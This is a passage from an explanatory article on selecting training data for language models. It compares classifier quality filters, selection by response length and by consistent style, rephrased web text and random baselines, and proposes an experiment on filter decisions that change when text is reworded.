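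Nait Saada and colleagues say this happens because the classifier gives higher scores to reference texts that are unlike web text, and those texts happen to be closer to the benchmarks. They compared the filter with a method that selects web text to match the reference set as a whole. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and LLM-written answers, models trained on the matched text predicted the reference set better than models trained on the filtered text, but answered fewer benchmark questions correctly.

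In another experiment, they tested whether a developer with unlimited reference text would still gain from filtering. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of their web text and treated this selection as a new reference set, large enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and selected the top 1% of the web text by that classifier's score. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the new reference set.

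The "reference set" was itself filtered web text, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment compared a loose selection with a much stricter one, and stricter selection had already raised accuracy in the paper's other tests. Training a third model on the 1% of text that the original classifier scored highest would show whether the second round of filtering added any benefit.

At least one of these filters relied on a surface feature. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it learned to give short texts higher scores. Removing the shorter texts from the OpenOrca sample didn't fix this until Nait Saada and colleagues also chose shorter web pages as the negative examples. Yet OpenOrca was one of the reference sets for which stricter filtering improved accuracy. A filter can therefore reward an irrelevant feature and still help, although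 this one might have helped more if length hadn't affected its scores.

### Data-conditioning

Benchmark accuracy shows whether a selection is useful for certain tests. Nait Saada and colleagues wanted a more general definition of quality, and proposed a property they call data-conditioning. A dataset $D_{\text{clean}}$ is better conditioned than $D_{\text{dirty}}$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\le\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}})$$

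Here $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\theta_{\text{dirty}}$ are the weights of models trained on equal numbers of examples from the clean and dirty datasets, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta,D)$ is the loss of the model with weights $\theta$ on the texts in $D$. The condition holds when the model trained on clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as the one trained on dirty data.

With perfect training, clean data would have no advantage, because no other data would prepare a model for a kind of text better than that text itself. But real training is limited, and a model may learn more about language from a thousand clear documents than from a thousand garbled ones. The researchers' test with shuffled documents is based on this possibility, and data selected by classifier score failed it.

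Noise alone does not explain the failure. Nait Saada and colleagues divided web text into bands by its OpenOrca score and trained a model on each band. Models trained on middle bands predicted the bottom 30% better than a model trained on the bottom 30%, as expected if the score measures quality. But they also predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5%. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

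This failure may not matter to a developer who wants a model to answer science questions, which the definition doesn't cover, and who has little interest in how well it predicts adverts. But the test does show that the score isn't a general scale of quality, since a higher score isn't always better. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that developers should see classifier filtering only as a way to fit training data to later tests.

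They also conclude that such filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and recommend against using it to select a tiny "golden" subset. If they are right, wording matters less than the flip rates suggest. A page of gibberish that scores far below the cutoff will still be removed if a rewording moves its score by a few tenths of a point.

The results only partly support the idea that these filters improve models by removing bad text. If that were the whole benefit, accuracy should level off once most of the bad text was gone, but a model trained on the top-scoring 1% of text did better than one trained on the top 20%. FineWeb-Edu also removes 92% of a dataset that had already passed several filters, so much of what it removes must be readable. Among acceptable pages, the classifier's preference for one style can determine which ones it keeps.

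### Choosing the longest responses

Length is the easiest surface feature to select for, and in instruction tuning it works surprisingly well. As a baseline, Fu and colleagues selected only the longest 5% of responses in Alpaca-GPT-4. Trained on these, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.82 over eight benchmarks and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 56.88. Selecting by IFD gave 46.94 and 56.81, about a tenth of a point higher for Llama and a tenth lower for Qwen.

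Sorting by length also beat both methods in the comparison that depend on ratings from OpenAI's models. It did especially well on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it ranked first on both base models, even though that benchmark adjusts for the length of the responses being judged.

The unusual GSM8K results inflate the lead over random selection. Without GSM8K, choosing the longest responses beat random selection by 1.4 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. Those gains are similar to IFD's, so a developer could have gotten most of IFD's benefit just by counting tokens.

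In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested selection by length on two much larger collections. OpenHermes 2.5 contains over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them generated by LLMs. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and they used about 440,000 of those in English. They grouped similar examples into clusters and selected by length within each cluster, for a total of 10,000 examples. The table compares this method with IFD and five random selections of the same size. The averages for random selection come from the published results of the five runs.

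| Selection | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five | 53.00 | 53.35 | 58.11 | 59.16 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 51.64–54.01 | 52.79–54.35 | 57.04–59.26 | 58.52–59.55 |
| IFD | 48.69 | 53.08 | 55.13 | 57.43 |
| Length within clusters | 56.23 | 55.51 | 58.20 | 58.58 |

Selecting by length beat every random run on both collections with Llama, but made no clear difference with Qwen. Xia and colleagues think weaker base models gain most from long texts. The clusters may also have helped, since they force the selection to cover many kinds of example.

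Length can therefore be a meaningful signal of data quality in some settings. A long response may contain more reasoning steps or give the model more tokens to learn from. But these results don't show that adding words to a response would make it better training data. The longest responses in a collection differ from the others in many ways, and none of these studies trained a model on padded versions of short responses.

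### Consistent style

A filter that prefers one style could also help even if that style is no better than others. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond, and the model may learn faster if all the examples respond in the same way.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SCAR* with three versions of the answers to the same instructions: the human answers, LLM rewrites that kept their meaning, and answers the LLM wrote without seeing the human ones. The coding instructions came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the general ones came from LIMA, a small curated dataset. After dropping rewrites that were much more or less predictable than the originals, they had 944 coding examples and 407 general ones.

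They trained one model on each version and had GPT-4 rate a sample of 100 answers for helpfulness and correctness. The coding results come from running the code the trained models wrote. For the win rates, an LLM compared the trained models' answers to general questions with answers from a version of GPT-4.

| Training answers | Helpfulness / correctness, coding | Coding problems solved at first attempt | Win rate, general questions |
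|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.29 / 3.70 | 26.56% | 1.93% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.44 / 3.70 | 29.82% | 3.64% |
| New, by GPT-3.5 | 3.32 / 3.45 | 31.00% | 5.67% |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 2.65 / 2.68 | 26.61% | 3.77% |
| New, by Llama 2 13B | 1.85 / 1.70 | 26.42% | 6.22% |

Rewriting the human answers with GPT-3.5 hardly changed their ratings, but models trained on the rewritten answers solved 3.3 percentage points more of the coding problems. A rater that gave both versions the same score would look stable, but its scores would not reflect a difference that mattered for training. Conversely, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 13B's new coding answers far below the human ones, but models trained on the two sets solved almost the same share of problems at the first attempt.

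Li and colleagues attribute the gains to consistency. One measure they used was the number of different words in each answer as a share of its total words. In the coding data, the standard deviation of this ratio fell from 24.2 for human answers to 8.2 for GPT-3.5's rewrites. In the general data it fell only from 20.5 to 18.4, yet the win rate nearly doubled, so consistency may not be the whole explanation. The rewrites may also have been clearer, or closer to text that the base model could already produce. For general questions, the LLM judge may prefer answers that sound like an LLM's, but that can't explain the coding results, which depend on whether the code runs correctly.

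They then built a ranking model to select examples in a consistent style, and its training included a minimum quality requirement. OLMo-7B, an open model, had a win rate of 5.64% after training on 5,000 examples the ranker selected and 3.86% after training on all 320,000. When they removed the quality requirement and trained the ranker on Llama 2 13B's answers, it tended to pick consistent examples that were wrong or unhelpful. Consistent style therefore seems to help among answers of similar quality, but it can't replace quality.

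A style-sensitive score might prefer bulleted answers for no good reason, but a developer who used it could still get a better model because the selected answers would all have the same format. This benefit is less likely in pretraining, where a model has to learn to read many kinds of text.

### Training on rephrased web text

If pages rewritten in an encyclopedic style train better models, a classifier may be right to score them higher. The closest evidence comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They had an LLM rewrite web pages as clearer and more coherent prose, as questions and answers, and as textbook chapters. For each of the three styles, they made datasets with 100%, 67% and 33% rewritten text, and the rest was ordinary web text. These nine datasets were part of a larger study in which they trained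 over 2,000 models, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters.

Ardalani and colleagues found that mixtures of rewritten and ordinary text consistently produced better models than either kind alone. The best proportion changed with model size and the amount of computation. The study measured how well the models predicted other text, not how well they answered benchmark questions, so it doesn't show how much rewriting would raise MMLU scores.

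The advantage of mixing rewritten and original pages gives some support to classifiers that favour polished text. If rewritten pages can improve a dataset, a page may deserve a higher score after rewriting, even when its facts are the same. But another polished page adds less to a dataset that already has many, and a score based on a single page can't reflect that.

Evidence that rewriting web text in a particular style helps is also not evidence that filtering for that style helps. Rewriting changes the style of the pages but keeps their range of subjects, whereas filtering leaves the text unchanged and discards pages written in other styles, along with their subject matter.

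### Comparisons with random selection

A quality score has to do better than choosing examples at random, and in instruction tuning many don't. Xia and colleagues tested six methods that don't need a stronger outside model to do the scoring, and none consistently beat random selection by more than a point. Two of the six, IFD and SelectIT, fell below the random average in all four combinations of model and collection. SelectIT includes a form of stability requirement, since it has a model rate each example under several differently worded prompts and lowers the score when the ratings disagree.

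Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection. Their statistical test is weak because it pools results from benchmarks whose scores range from about 30 to over 80, so it probably couldn't detect a difference of one or two points. In the unpooled results, a few methods beat all five random runs on one collection or the other. ZIP, which selects sets of examples that compress poorly, did so on WildChat with both models.

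Researchers found that IFD selected examples with very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens in OpenHermes. They attribute this to the effect of length on perplexity. A short instruction may also give the model less information about the response, which would raise IFD without making the example more useful.

Variety seems to matter more than the scores in these collections. When Xia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters and took the highest-scoring ones from each, results rose by 4.9 points on Llama and 3.2 on Qwen for selection by cross-entropy (the loss on each example). For IFD, they rose by 2.4 points on Llama and fell by 0.5 on Qwen. In a collection from many sources, a score may mostly separate one source from another, which would leave only a few kinds of text at the top of the ranking, while random selection keeps the original variety.

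Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found much the same with a pool of 5.8 million examples. They tried seven scoring methods on the smaller pools. Results from four of these, all based on low-compute scores or embeddings, got worse or barely changed as the pool grew. When they selected 326,000 examples to train one model for seven benchmarks, only two methods beat a random selection that drew equally from each source. That selection scored three points higher than ordinary random selection.

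The best method, RDS+, selects training examples whose internal representations in a model resemble those of sample questions from the benchmarks, rather than scoring quality. It averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, and about matched a model trained on the whole pool. RDS+ had an advantage because its selection was based on questions like those in the tests.

In a smaller study, *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) also found that selection strategies were not consistently competitive when the dataset, the number of selected examples or the benchmark changed. Differences between studies make it hard to say which conditions favour selection. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares several studies that select examples for particular tasks, including the one by Ivison and colleagues, and finds that they differ in how they represent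 texts, measure similarity, choose examples from the ranking and decide how many to select.

Filtering may still help in pretraining. Instruction datasets have usually been through some selection already, so a random sample of one is fairly good. A random sample of the web contains a lot of menus and adverts, so a filter can improve on it much more easily.

### Gains on one test and losses on another

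An average score may not show how a filter affects different abilities. The table shows some of Ivison and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B after training on 326,000 selected examples. AlpacaEval tests open-ended chat, TyDiQA tests multilingual question answering, and SQuAD tests answering questions with a phrase from a given passage.

| Selection | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TyDiQA | SQuAD | Average of seven |
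|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 43.2 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 87.9 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 45.7 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 50.2 | 56.3 | 89.0 | 50.9 |

IFD did far better than random selection on AlpacaEval but worse on most of the other tests, and on SQuAD it lost over 70 points. Ivison and colleagues think this is because IFD favours particular sources within the pool, and that training on responses written by GPT models raises AlpacaEval scores.

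The drop on SQuAD probably exaggerates the damage. A model trained on long, conversational responses may lose points for giving the right phrase inside a paragraph. Without SQuAD, IFD trails balanced random selection by about 2 points on average instead of 12. That average includes losses of 6 points on MMLU and 11 on TyDiQA.

Selecting for similarity to chat questions had a related effect even without a quality score. In an experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, Ivison and colleagues gave RDS+ sample questions from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, instead of samples from all seven tests. AlpacaEval rose to 84.5, from 72.4 with balanced random selection, while SQuAD fell from 87.4 to 66.3 and TyDiQA from 68.8 to 49.4. With Llama 2 and the older pool, the same choice of samples had caused much smaller losses.

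Pretraining filters show a milder form of this trade-off. The FineWeb-Edu model was better than the plain FineWeb model at predicting scientific papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts. Ardalani and colleagues compared models trained on 14 datasets made with simple filters, such as rules about offensive content or sentence length, and tested them on about twenty kinds of text, including emails, subtitles and legal documents. The filters' ranking on one kind of text agreed only moderately with their ranking on another, so a filter chosen for one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

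The narrower selection can exclude writing by some groups of people as well as some subjects. For example, the older GPT-3 filter gave lower scores to school newspapers from poorer and more rural areas. Anyone who wants their text in a training set could also raise its score by writing in the style the filter rewards, without improving the content.

A gain for a small model may not carry over to a large one. Ardalani and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets changed with scale. To see how, suppose that the part of the loss which more data can remove falls with the number of training tokens $D$, in billions, as

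$$\text{filtered: }1.0\times D^{-0.20}\qquad\text{unfiltered: }1.3\times D^{-0.28}$$

These numbers are invented, but researchers usually fit this form to such results. The filtered data gives the lower value with 1 billion tokens (1.0 against 1.3), but the unfiltered data gives the lower value with 100 billion (0.36 against 0.40). The curves cross at about 27 billion tokens, so an experiment with 8 billion would lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset for a long training run.

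### The missing experiment

No study discussed here has trained models specifically on texts whose keep-or-discard decisions flip after rewording. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured the flips but didn't train any models. In *SCAR*, Li and colleagues trained models on original and reworded answers, but didn't select answers based on whether rewording changed their scores.

A suitable experiment would start with a large random sample of web pages and an LLM rewrite of each. A developer would score both versions with the filter and select the pages that fail as written but pass once reworded. One model would train on the original versions of these pages and another on the reworded versions, with everything else the same. Two more models would train on unedited pages, one on pages that pass in both versions and the other on pages that fail in both, to show how text that is clearly good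 or clearly bad by the filter's standard affects a model's performance.

Rewriting may improve any page, whatever happens to its score. The experiment therefore also needs original and reworded versions of pages whose decision didn't change. If $R$ and $O$ are the results of training on reworded and original text, the quantity of interest is

$$(R_{\text{flip}}-O_{\text{flip}})-(R_{\text{same}}-O_{\text{same}})$$

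A positive value would mean that rewriting helps more on the pages that the filter changed its mind about, so the higher scores carry some information about usefulness. The comparison with the two sets of unedited pages would then help to locate the error:

| Result for the pages that flip | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Reworded text trains a clearly better model, beyond the general benefit of rewriting | The higher score was at least partly right |
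| Both versions do as well as pages that always pass | The filter was wrong to reject the originals |
| Both versions do as badly as pages that always fail | The filter was wrong to accept the rewrites |

The amount of rewriting would be manageable for a small model. Nait Saada and colleagues trained their 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens. If half of those tokens came from pages that flip, and 6% of pages do, the developer would need to rewrite about 67 billion tokens to get enough. Rewriting only pages just below the cutoff would take less compute, but it would miss pages like the chocolate tea review, whose score rose by more than two points.

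The developer would also need to repeat the training. Suppose that repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 benchmark points, and that each of the four groups in the formula gets five runs. The standard error of the result would be

$$0.5\times\sqrt{\frac{4}{5}}\approx0.45$$

so the 95% interval would extend about 0.9 points in each direction. Many of the gains reported for selection methods are smaller than that. The tests should include chat, reading and several kinds of unseen text, since a result on science questions alone could favour the encyclopedic versions for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

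The same design works in reverse for pages that pass the filter as written but fail when rewritten in a chatty style. These pages are already in the datasets that developers use. If a model trained on them is no better than one trained on chatty pages with similar content that the filter rejected, the filter accepted them because of their style.
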